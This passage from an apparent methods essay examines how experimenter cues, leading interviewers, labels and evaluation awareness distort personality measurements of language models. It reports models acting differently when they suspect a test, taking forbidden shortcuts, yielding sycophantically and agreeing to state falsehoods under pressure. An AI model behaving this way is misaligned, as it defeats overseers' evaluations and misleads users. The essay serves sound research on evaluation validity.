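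All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, for example, one model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, but then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. Overall, though, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test (24 percent of runs) than when it did not (39 percent).

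That comparison shows only a correlation, since a dangerous task may both look more like a test and prompt more caution. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models' statements that they are being tested often accompany safer behavior, but adding or deleting such statements has at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The newest models may differ. A blog post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark of agent behavior. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it, 53 percent with it). The result comes from one line in one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative.

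Kaplan calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any behavioral instrument. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Where the comparison with Hans holds

Like Hans's tapping, a model's trait score can follow a signal from the questioner, who may not notice the signal and may credit the result to the subject. The persona prompts are the closest parallel to Hans. If a prompt describes someone as gloomy and the model then scores high for depression on a questionnaire, the model has repeated what the researcher wrote, much as Hans tapped out numbers that his questioners already had in mind.

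The cue is easier to study in a language model than it was in Hans. Pfungst had to discover the cue before he could test it, but a language model's cue is in the prompt, where anyone with the file can read it. A researcher can delete it, put it back or reverse it while holding every other word fixed, and can run 625 versions without tiring the model. If each prompt starts a new session, the model also keeps no memory of earlier prompts, whereas Hans learned from the carrots he was given as rewards.

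However, researchers cannot tell from the recorded prompt alone which words affected the scores. Outside researchers may also not see the whole prompt, because a company can place its own instructions ahead of theirs.

Roman numerals in a prompt may shift a score even when the researcher has no hypothesis. Such a prompt artifact becomes an expectancy effect when the researcher tries several prompts and keeps the one whose scores look sensible. Researchers can prevent this by fixing a set of prompts in advance and reporting the scores from all of them. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and counts them as one question in the statistics, just as five clips of one mouse count as one mouse. He also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference.

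### Sensitivity to context as the trait

Some researchers would reply that a model's personality consists of how it changes with context. A person who is lively with friends and quiet at work has a stable pattern, even though a single extraversion score doesn't describe them well in either setting. A model may likewise be stable in how it responds to different roles.

Vasiliuk and colleagues measure how prompt wording changes a model's trait scores. They add a sentence to a persona description, meant to raise or lower one trait, and check whether the score moves in that direction. In large instruction-trained models, it did so 98 to 100 percent of the time when the sentence was strongly worded. They take this as evidence that the questionnaire works, though their measure gives a higher score to models that change their answers to fit the prompt.

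The reply is a good one for cues that carry meaning. If a model gives the same answers as a shy persona and as an outgoing one, its consistency may only mean that it failed to use the persona. Schwager and colleagues make this point about the smallest Llama model, whose answers barely changed when some parts of the prompt did.

But the reply does not cover prompt changes that leave the meaning the same. If a model agrees more with "is talkative" when the options run from A to E, that may be a reproducible fact about the model, but it isn't evidence of extraversion. The pattern also has to extend beyond the questionnaire. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the instruction to be agreeable changed how the models described themselves but not whether they gave in to a user, so it showed that the questionnaire answers were sensitive to the instruction.

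A defender of context sensitivity could therefore report a separate score for each role or situation, and how much that score varies across equivalent prompts. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging a persona's answers over all 625 prompts and comparing the result with the scores of people who took the same questionnaire, but they have not tried this. If scores differ more between roles than between wordings, and the roles also predict behavior, the pattern can reasonably be called a trait.

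Signs of a test are harder to classify. A note about a safety review carries meaning, and a person might reasonably answer more carefully after reading it. Whether a similar change in a model's answers counts as part of the trait depends on what the researcher wants to know. The change is the result if the researcher is studying how the model responds to oversight, but it is an artifact if the aim is to predict how the model will treat its users, who attach no such note.

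## Interviewers who lead a model toward the expected answer

A researcher writes a questionnaire prompt before seeing any answers, but an interviewer reads each answer before choosing what to ask next, so the expected answer can influence every turn of the conversation. The interviewer may be a person or another language model.

### Leading, following up and stopping

An interviewer can lead a model through the wording of a question. "How do you feel about your lack of memory?" presents the missing memory as a loss before the model has mentioned it. The wording also affects later answers in the conversation, because the model receives the whole transcript each time it replies. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which two Claude models reported having experiences in 0 to 2 percent of control runs, but in 100 percent of runs when a self-referential opening preceded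 the same question.

Neutral questions can also lead a model if the interviewer asks them only after unexpected answers. Suppose a model gives the expected answer 30 percent of the time, and "Are you sure?" makes it switch 40 percent of the time, whatever it answered first. An interviewer who challenges only the unexpected answers ends up with the expected one in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58 percent of interviews. One who challenges every answer gets it in 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 46 percent, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from when the interviewer asks.

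Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, reported that the model expressed uncertainty when asked whether it was conscious, and usually gave a qualified "yes" if pressed for a more definite answer. To interpret that "yes", a reader would need to know how often the model changed its answer when interviewers pressed it just as hard after a "yes".

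Finally, an interviewer can stop as soon as the expected answer arrives, which statisticians call optional stopping. If the model gives that answer with probability p on each independent try, then

chance of getting it within n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives an answer 30 percent of the time, an interviewer who asks up to five independent times, stopping when that answer appears, will get it in 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent of interviews. An interviewer hoping for the opposite answer, which the model gives 70 percent of the time, would get it in 99.8 percent. Both could publish genuine transcripts that support contradictory conclusions.

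Recording every try solves most of the problem. The interviews above average 0.83 expected answers in 2.77 tries, which is 30 percent again. But the researcher has to pool the tries from all the interviews. Averaging each interview's success rate would give 49 percent, because the interviews that succeed on the first try count as 100 percent.

Tries are independent only if each one starts a new session. Within one conversation, a model that always sticks to its first answer would give the expected answer in 30 percent of interviews, however often the interviewer asked. If the chance instead rose to 50 percent on each try after the first, the expected answer would appear within five tries in about 96 percent of interviews.

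### People who re-prompt until the answer is right

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compared reasoning tests of language models to the case of Clever Hans in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. He described a person who knows the solution to a problem and keeps prompting a model until it gives the right answer. In his view, the model only guesses and the person steers it toward the correct guess, perhaps without meaning to, so the person deserves the credit. He doubted that this method would be much use to someone who could not check the answer.

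The experiments behind the argument used planning problems from Blocks World, where a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. After the team disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to ordinary planning software, GPT-4 solved one problem and Claude 3 Opus none.

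On a puzzle about coloring the points of a network so that connected points differ, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own work, because it failed to recognize correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. When a reliable checking program did the re-prompting, performance in Blocks World rose to 82 percent within 15 rounds, but it reached only about 10 percent when the names were disguised.

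However, the checking program both told the model what was wrong and stopped when a plan was right. Stopping can raise a score even without useful feedback. A model with an independent 35 percent chance on each try would succeed within 15 tries 99.8 percent of the time. The actual success rate was lower, probably because some problems were much harder for the model than others. To measure what the feedback contributes, a researcher can compare a checker that only replies "try again" with one that lists the errors.

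These scores come from models released by mid-2024 and are out of date. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, trying approaches and discarding those that fail, and they solve far harder problems in a single reply. The comparison with Hans doesn't apply to those replies, because nobody can steer a model that gets no messages between the question and the answer. Kambhampati's broader claim that language models cannot plan or check their own work has not held up, but his warning still applies whenever someone who knows the answer keeps replying to the model.

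Researchers can also push a model away from the expected answer. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) had models debate a user who argued for the opposing answer, so a model had to defend a correct answer as well as reach it. If the model keeps its answer, it cannot have gotten that answer from the user.

The warning matters more for studies of character than for puzzles, because a program can verify that a plan works but not that "anxious" is the right description of a model. Interviewers may therefore stop asking once the model gives the answer they expect.

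### Sycophancy

An interviewer can lead a model toward the expected answer if the model is sycophantic, that is, tends to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes this tendency to training for helpfulness, which can inadvertently teach models to put helpfulness ahead of accuracy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes several forms of sycophancy. Under pressure, a model may give up a correct answer (regressive sycophancy) or correct a wrong one (progressive sycophancy). A person who challenges only wrong answers will see only the progressive kind, which looks like reasoning. Models may also agree with a user's opinions on subjects such as politics, or protect the user's self-image by validating feelings and accepting doubtful premises. Agreement with opinions is the closest parallel to an interview about character, which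 has no answer key.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, using five kinds of pressure. Mistral-Small-4 had the highest average rate of sycophancy in its written reasoning, at 61 percent after one message and 57 percent over several turns. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's rate was 26 percentage points lower over several turns than after one message, while the other three models showed no such decrease. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better when repeated. A test with one message therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in a long interview.

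Most earlier benchmarks used short or scripted exchanges. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply, as a determined interviewer would.

A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. If an unsure model answers A in 60 percent of sessions and B in 40 percent, two separate sessions will give different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) without any pressure. Researchers need a control in which the user asks again without favoring an answer, and should count only the changes toward the user's position beyond those seen in the control. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses model judges to record the tested model's position before and after pressure, without asking them to decide whether the reply is sycophantic.

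### Models as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to act as psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist, using questions from a published list and reassurances such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". The models described their initial training as a chaotic childhood, later corrections as punishment, and replacement by a newer model as a lasting threat. Claude repeatedly declined the role.

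No prompt had described training as traumatic, and the therapist used a standard set of follow-ups. But the researchers do not mention using a therapist who was unaware of what they were looking for.

A further 525 sessions used scripts written in advance. Coders who could not see the condition labels marked eleven themes in the answers, including shame, replaceability and pressure from evaluation. In one experiment, 100 sessions ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Every session used the same open questions, but the interviewer's manner differed.

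| Interviewer's manner | Average anxiety score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, who asks for each answer to be restated | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who invites the model to reject talk of feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

The models recognized the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition cannot explain the differences in scores, but the interviewers' scripts can. The cognitive therapist announced at the start that the model would have to restate its views in a "less catastrophic way", which presupposes that its views were catastrophic. After each answer, the therapist asked the model to find a part that sounded like "a global negative belief". The last script in the table led the model in the opposite direction. Because the score moved from 0 to 14 depending on the interviewer,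 it does not measure a trait.

Khadangi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the themes reflect a stable pattern in the models. The themes persisted when the interview was neutral, when the interviewer contradicted the model's story, and when every question started a new conversation, which reduced their total by only about 4 percent. The conversation did have some effect, since the themes became more frequent over a continuous interview and less frequent across separate sessions.

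The models' first answers contained 2.33 themes on average, so the themes did not require a long conversation. Khadangi and colleagues also emphasize that this average was identical in continuous and restarted interviews, but that adds no evidence because both groups had received the same text at that point.

The main weakness is that the questions hardly changed. The published question lists all ask the model about something it fears and about a time it felt it had "failed". The question "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" produced the most themes, about 4.5 per answer, and pressure from evaluation is one of the themes. A workplace-style review, meant to show that the pattern appears outside therapy, asked which failures the model worried about. The theme count also includes plain descriptions of training and limits, so an accurate answer about a model's "earliest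 days" raises it.

The study therefore had neutral scripts, fixed questions and blind coding, but no script based on the opposite hypothesis. Such a script might ask what the model is most confident about, when it succeeded, and what its "inner supporter" tells it. If shame and fear of replacement still appeared, they would probably come from the models. If the models described a happy childhood just as fluently, the themes would be in large part due to the questions.

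### Automated interviewers

A model used as the interviewer can conduct hundreds of interviews, and its instructions are on record. But if those instructions name the trait to look for, the interviewer starts with an expectation, as Rosenthal's students did.

Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, interview Claude Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of Mythos Preview's situation. Opus 4.6 varied its style and follow-up questions. At the end, Mythos Preview rated its own feelings on a seven-point scale. Of the ratings, 43.2 percent were mildly negative, 20.9 percent neutral and 33.8 percent mildly positive.

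Anthropic also used the control missing from the therapy study. It told some interviewers to lead the model in a positive direction and others in a negative one, then compared the average ratings. The leading somewhat swayed Mythos Preview, but the model usually kept its main position and objected when the interviewer seemed too biased. It was harder to lead than the early Opus 4 models.

Newer models do not always resist pressure better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often agrees to say things it knows are false when it considers them fairly harmless.

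A model's resistance to leading questions does not establish a trait either. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if its training had taught it how to. A trained answer could stay the same with every interviewer and still show little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

Who the interviewer claims to be can also affect a model's answers. When asked plainly in forced choices, Mythos Preview chose changes that would benefit itself over giving a user minor help 59 percent of the time. When the question began by naming Anthropic's model welfare team, it did so 83 or 91 percent of the time (the company gives both figures). *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* describes a similar effect on the later Claude Mythos 5. Readings of its internal activity showed more joy and less fear when the question mentioned that team.

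Anthropic also hired a psychiatrist, who interviewed Mythos Preview for about 20 hours and found a relatively healthy personality with worries about being alone and having to earn its worth. The company describes no blinding and no second interviewer, so the psychiatrist's expectations may have influenced the questions and the interpretation. Results from the psychiatrist's other test are easier to compare across models because it used 475 fixed prompts, 75 of them controls. A model judge labeled 2 percent of Mythos Preview's replies and 15 percent of Claude Opus 4's as showing psychological defenses, such as denial.

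### Pfungst's test for an interview

Pfungst compared questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a language model by holding the same interviews with and without an interviewer who knows the hypothesis. The simplest version removes the interviewer's choices. The researcher sets the questions, follow-ups and number of turns in advance, keeps to them whatever the model answers, and reports every session.

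| Control | Leading questions | Selective follow-ups | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Remain if the script contains them | Removed | Removed |
| Interviewer who does not know the hypothesis | Removed unless the researcher supplied them | No longer favor the hypothesis | No longer favors the hypothesis |
| Interviewers told opposite hypotheses | Measured together with the other two | Measured together with the other two | Measured together with the other two |

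Suppose interviewers who know the expected answer and may try up to five times obtain it in 83 percent of interviews, while interviewers who don't know it and have the same limit record it as the final answer in 30 percent. The 53-point difference comes from knowing the expected answer.

*Towards a Clever Hans Test* proposes a way to check judgments about whether an AI is sentient. One model interviews another at least twice, and the researcher leads the interviewer to expect something different each time. If the tested model seems sentient only when its interviewer expects it to be, the interviewer probably produced the impression.

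It is hard to keep an interviewer unaware of the hypothesis. Someone who has to ask a dozen questions about fear and failure will guess it, and a model given the same questions may too. Mixing in questions about other traits helps, as does hiding which model is being interviewed, although the interviewer may recognize the model's writing style.

Fixed scripts also keep interviewers from following up. First answers are often shallow, and a good interviewer who asks more may find something that nobody thought to put in the script. Researchers can still benefit from follow-up questions by using free interviews to form a hypothesis and scripted ones, in new sessions, to test it. Khadangi and colleagues worked in this order. Their scripts would have been a stronger test if some had encouraged the models just as much to describe a good life.

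## Blind scoring of open-ended model outputs

A coder assigns a trait score to a model's free text after the model has finished writing it, so the coder's expectations can affect the score but not the text.

### Cues between the prompt and the score

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a persona makes a model more extraverted. It asks the model 200 times how it would spend a free afternoon, 100 times with a system prompt that describes an outgoing person and 100 times without one. A model judge then scores each answer for extraversion from 1 to 5. Five kinds of cue can tell the judge which answers the laboratory expects to score high:

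- **Condition labels.** A script may paste a file name such as "extravert_017" into the judge's prompt along with the answer.
- **The model's name.** In a study that compares models, the judge may react to a model's reputation.
- **The prompt beside the answer.** If the script sends the whole transcript, the judge reads the persona description before the answer.
- **The trait in the scoring instructions.** "Rate extraversion" reveals the topic of the study, though not which answers came from the persona.
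- **Trait words in the answer.** The model may repeat its persona, for example by starting with "As an outgoing person".

A script can delete labels, names and persona prompts without changing the answer. Telling the judge which trait to score is less harmful on its own, because it may raise or lower all 200 scores but doesn't reveal which group an answer came from. It matters more when the answers contain trait words. A judge looking for extraversion may give an answer a high score for the phrase "As an outgoing person" and overlook that the rest describes an afternoon alone with a book.

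### What the judge sees in a steering study

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used activation steering instead of a persona prompt to change how models answered. They compared a model's internal activity on text that was high and low in a trait, then added a scaled version of the difference to its activity while it answered questions. They tested this on five open-weight models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

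The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Trait | Steered up | Baseline | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Neuroticism | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average | 4.24 | 3.12 | 1.60 |

The judge's template names the trait, lists factors to consider, and then gives the question and one answer. For openness, the factors include curiosity, imagination and willingness to try new experiences. The template has no slot for the condition or the model's name, and steering uses no persona prompt that could leak. The most direct cues are therefore missing if the team sent each answer separately. The appendix is slightly unclear about this, because it describes the evaluation prompts as containing the responses from all three conditions.

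The judge is still told the trait, so an answer can reveal which way the model was steered. One question asks a frequent painter whether they try different techniques or stick to familiar ones. The model steered toward openness replied that it loved experimenting and was "never afraid" to step out of its comfort zone, while the model steered away from openness wrote, "I'm not very good at trying new things." Both answers nearly repeat the judge's list of factors, so a judge could score them correctly by matching words.

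| Possible cue | In the published template | In a stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition and model name | Hidden | Hidden |
| Question | Shown | Shown if every condition received the same one |
| Trait and its factors | Shown | Mixed with other traits |
| Trait words in the answer | Shown | Also scored with those words replaced |

Mixing in other traits would also help show whether steering toward one trait raises scores on another. Bhandari and colleagues report scores only for the trait they were steering. Steering toward openness may have raised extraversion scores too, because the directions for the two traits in the model's internal activity overlapped strongly (a similarity of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical directions), although the researchers adjusted pairs that overlapped this much. The judge's factors for extraversion also include enthusiasm, and the answer about painting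 is enthusiastic.

As printed, the second template, labeled as the fluency template, asks the judge to rate how strongly the response reflects the trait, just as the trait template does. But Llama's answers with neuroticism steered down scored 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency, and a judge would be unlikely to give such different scores if asked the same question twice. The team probably used different instructions from the ones it printed. This matters because the team used the fluency scores to decide how strongly to steer.

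### People who know that a model wrote the text

In the early study *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the author changes how well people recognize traits. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas such as "introverted" and "antagonistic" and had them write 800-word personal stories. To remove one cue, they told the models not to mention their personality traits. Crowdworkers then judged the writer's personality from GPT-4's stories. For some traits, their judgments matched the assigned persona up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

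The crowdworkers' accuracy fell when they knew that an AI had written the stories. In an early version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues reported a drop of more than 10 percent for some traits. The crowdworkers also found the stories less personal, but their ratings of readability, coherence and believability hardly changed.

Here the label made it harder to detect a real difference between the stories, so a label does not always favor the researcher's hypothesis. The readers may have doubted that a program could have a personality and moved their ratings toward the middle of the scale. Jiang and colleagues treated a 3 on the five-point scale as neutral. If they counted neutral ratings as misses, this shift alone would have lowered the accuracy.

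Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, found a larger effect in a different task. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four author labels or no label. Comments with logical fallacies scored 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label.

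Blinding would have prevented both effects. In many trait studies, human coders will know that a model wrote the text because the study is about models, but researchers can still hide which model it was and what instructions it received.

### Model judges and source labels

Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings were similar under all the labels, with no significant difference between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

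Other tasks produced clear shifts. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people and eight model judges rate their trust in answers to health questions. The answers came from health professionals or GPT-4o, and each could be labeled "human" or "AI". People and all eight judges gave the same answer higher trust ratings when it was labeled "human", although not every judge's difference was significant.

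Both studies used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the contrast probably comes from the tasks. An argument's validity does not depend on who made it, but it is sensible to consider the source when deciding whether to trust medical advice. Trait scoring seems closer to judging medical advice. A coder deciding whether a friendly sentence reflects agreeableness or mere politeness may well use what they know about the writer.

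The largest of these experiments is reported in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), from the universities of Zurich and Oslo. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, once without a source and nine times with different named sources, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

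When no source was given, the judges' average agreement was above 90 percent. It fell for all four judges when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points for international politics. Deepseek rated a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was a person from China. It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Deepseek had compared the text with its expectation of the author, as a biased coder does with a condition label.

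Labels that name a particular model can also reverse a ranking. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts on ten titles and pick the best post for each. Claude chose its own posts 47 percent of the time without labels, 60 percent with correct labels and 18 percent when they carried Gemini's name. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 posts.

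In the same study, scores for separate qualities, such as coherence, moved by no more than 12 percentage points, while choices of the best post moved by up to 50. Choices can move more because a small change in score can reverse them. If two posts would score 84 and 83, a two-point bonus for the second reverses the choice but barely changes the average score.

### Written reasons do not reveal the bias

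Many researchers ask a model judge to explain its score. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations reveal bias. Six judges chose the better of two responses and gave a reason. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to the responses, swapped the labels, and counted how often the reasons mentioned them.

In one test, one response was labeled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku picked the first response 71 percentage points more often when that response had the newer date, but the date appeared in none of its explanations. On factual answers, the date appeared in 57 percent of Qwen3-235B's explanations, but its choices still shifted by 32 percentage points. Labels naming a human or a model as the source also shifted the judges' choices, and appeared in at most 2 percent of their explanations.

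These judges are older than the best current models, so the sizes of the shifts may be out of date. Swapping the labels is still a valid test, because it reveals a bias whether or not the judge reports it.

### Judges that score their own text

Self-preference is the tendency of a model judge to score its own output higher than other models' output. It is a serious concern for trait studies that use one company's model as both subject and judge. But a judge may score its own text higher because the text is better, or because it fits the judge's criteria for good writing.

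Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these explanations by removing the writing from the task. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, three of them significantly. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also ranked its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.003 points. Self-preference was also not significant in an analysis that kept all ten judges and let its size vary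 by judge.

The researchers then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Who had really made the selection changed the score by 0.02, which was not significant.

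Germani and Spitale found the opposite effect for three of their four judges, which agreed less with statements presented as their own than with the same statements presented without a source. Their judges already agreed with more than 90 percent of the material on average, so there was little room for an increase. The studies also used different tasks and comparisons. The direction can vary even within one task. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

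Researchers therefore cannot correct for a label by subtracting a standard amount. They have to hide the label or measure its effect in their own study.

### Swapping the labels

A label-swap test scores the same texts under true and false labels to measure how much the labels affect the scores. It uses the same logic as Burnham's experiment with correctly and incorrectly labeled rats. A false label can change only the scores, because the texts are already written.

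Suppose a judge scores steered and baseline answers with their true labels attached, and the steered answers come out 1.1 points higher. The laboratory then swaps the labels and has the judge score the same answers in new sessions. Now the steered answers come out 0.3 points lower. With true labels, the content and the label both favor the steered text. With swapped labels, they work against each other:

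content + label = 1.1

content − label = −0.3

Adding the equations gives 2 × content = 0.8, so the content accounts for 0.4 points. The label accounts for the other 0.7. The laboratory would have overstated the effect of steering nearly threefold if it had relied on the first result. The following invented averages would produce these differences:

| | Labeled "steered" | Labeled "baseline" |
|---|---|---|
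| Steered text | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Baseline text | 3.5 | 2.8 |

In this table the label adds 0.7 to both kinds of text, but other averages could give the same two differences. If steered text scored 3.9 under the "steered" label and 3.6 under the other, and baseline text scored 3.9 and 2.8, the average differences would still be 0.4 between texts and 0.7 between labels. But both kinds of text would score 3.9 under the "steered" label, so the judge would be ignoring the content whenever it saw that label. Laboratories should therefore report all four averages.

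The study by Sun and colleagues contains a real example. These are the average trust ratings from their 40 human participants:

| | Labeled "human" | Labeled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by health professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

With true labels, GPT-4o's answers led by 0.11 points (3.78 − 3.67). With swapped labels, they led by 0.36 (3.92 − 3.56). Averaged over the two conditions, the content favored GPT-4o by about 0.24 points, and the true labels reduced that lead by about 0.12. A study that showed only true labels would have found less than half of the content difference.

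Each text appears under both labels, so differences between texts cancel out of the estimated effect of the label. They still add noise to the estimated effect of the content, which needs more texts to be equally precise. People may also remember a text they have already scored. Sun and colleagues avoided this by never showing a participant the same answer under both labels.

A third round of scoring without labels shows which label changes the scores. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, six of the ten judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the "own" label.

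### A protocol for blind scoring

Most laboratories need the label-swap test only if they cannot hide the labels, or want to know how far an earlier study can be trusted. For a new study it is simpler to score blind from the start:

1. Fix the scoring instructions, the judges and the main comparison before scoring any answers from the study.
2. Save each answer under a random code. Delete the condition, the model's name, the persona prompt and phrases in which the model names itself or its developer. Someone who will not score the answers should check a sample for anything the script missed.
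3. Shuffle the answers from all conditions together.
4. Send each answer to the judge in a new session, so that the judge cannot compare a steered answer with a baseline one and work out which is which.
5. Ask for scores on several traits, including decoys that the study does not expect to change.
6. Use judges from at least three developers, and report each judge's results as well as the average.
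7. Have at least two people score a random sample from every condition without seeing the judges' scores.
8. After the scoring, ask the coders to guess the condition of each answer.
9. Attach the condition labels and compare the groups.

Decoy traits make it harder for coders to tell which trait the study is about. They also test whether a change in score is specific to the target trait. If steering toward openness raises the openness score by 1.1 points, extraversion by 0.9 and agreeableness by 0.8, the coders are probably responding to something general, such as cheerfulness. If only openness rises, the evidence that steering affects openness in particular is much stronger.

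Using several judges protects against the quirks of one model but not against a bias they share. All ten judges in the experiment by Chae and colleagues favored the "own" label, and all four of Germani and Spitale's judges marked down statements attributed to a person from China. Germani and Spitale advise users to run the same evaluation with and without the source, which detects a shared bias, in a press release carried by the German science news service idw.

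Coders should guess the conditions only after they finish scoring, and a model judge should do so in a new session, because asking about conditions reveals that the answers come from different groups. The laboratory can then calculate the blinding index described for the mouse study, but correct guesses may only mean that the steering worked, as they may with an effective drug. Researchers should not drop the answers whose condition coders guessed correctly. These would include the steered answers with the strongest trait expression, so the remaining answers would understate the effect.

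### Checking model judges against people

Model judges are usually checked against human scores, but people also disagree about personality. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), eight people scored about 288 model-written texts from −2 to +2 on each trait, with three people scoring each text. The researchers measured agreement between the scorers with a version of kappa for more than two coders, and decided the final scores by vote.

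The coders also highlighted the words that made them think of a trait. Researchers could test for echoed trait words by replacing the highlighted words with neutral ones, having new coders score the edited texts, and measuring how much of the difference between conditions remains.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) tested model judges directly on personality traits, because the team knew of no earlier study that had done so. Two people each made 1,010 judgments about individual traits, and the team compared these with judgments by several models. It measured agreement on whether a trait was relevant to a text separately from agreement on the trait's direction. A combined measure can mislead, because a model may agree with a person on direction whenever both mark a trait as relevant, yet mark it as relevant in twice as many texts. The team also tried counting a trait only when several model votes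 were unanimous, which should remove some of these extra detections.

When people check a model judge, they have to score the outputs before seeing its scores. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before judging were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. A laboratory that asks its staff to verify the judge's scores may therefore report high agreement that is weak evidence of accuracy.

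Agreement between people and judges does not prove that the score measures a trait, since both may respond to the same words. Every blind coder could give a text full of kind phrases a high agreeableness score, and that score could still predict behavior no better than the questionnaire answers did in Han and colleagues' experiment.

### Style as a clue to the condition

Deleting labels does not make a text anonymous, because a judge that knows what a model's writing looks like can still recover some of the information in the labels. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) tested whether a GPT-4o judge could identify who had written a passage, using 600 examples from six kinds of writing. The judge was 85 percent accurate on continuations written by a LLaMA model. On fiction and academic prose, it outperformed a program that compares writing style.

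The story selections in the study by Chae and colleagues contained no writing by the models, but a simple classifier still identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Even so, the judges showed no self-preference without labels. A text can contain information about its source without affecting the score, which is another reason to measure the coders' guesses instead of assuming that the blinding failed.

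Steering can leave more obvious traces. When Bhandari and colleagues steered a model away from conscientiousness, one sample answer about writing an essay broke down into fragments such as "I don I don wanna do this anymore!" A coder who reads that will suspect that someone has tampered with the model. A low conscientiousness score may then partly reflect the garbled text. A researcher could check this by scoring equally garbled answers produced without steering toward a trait.

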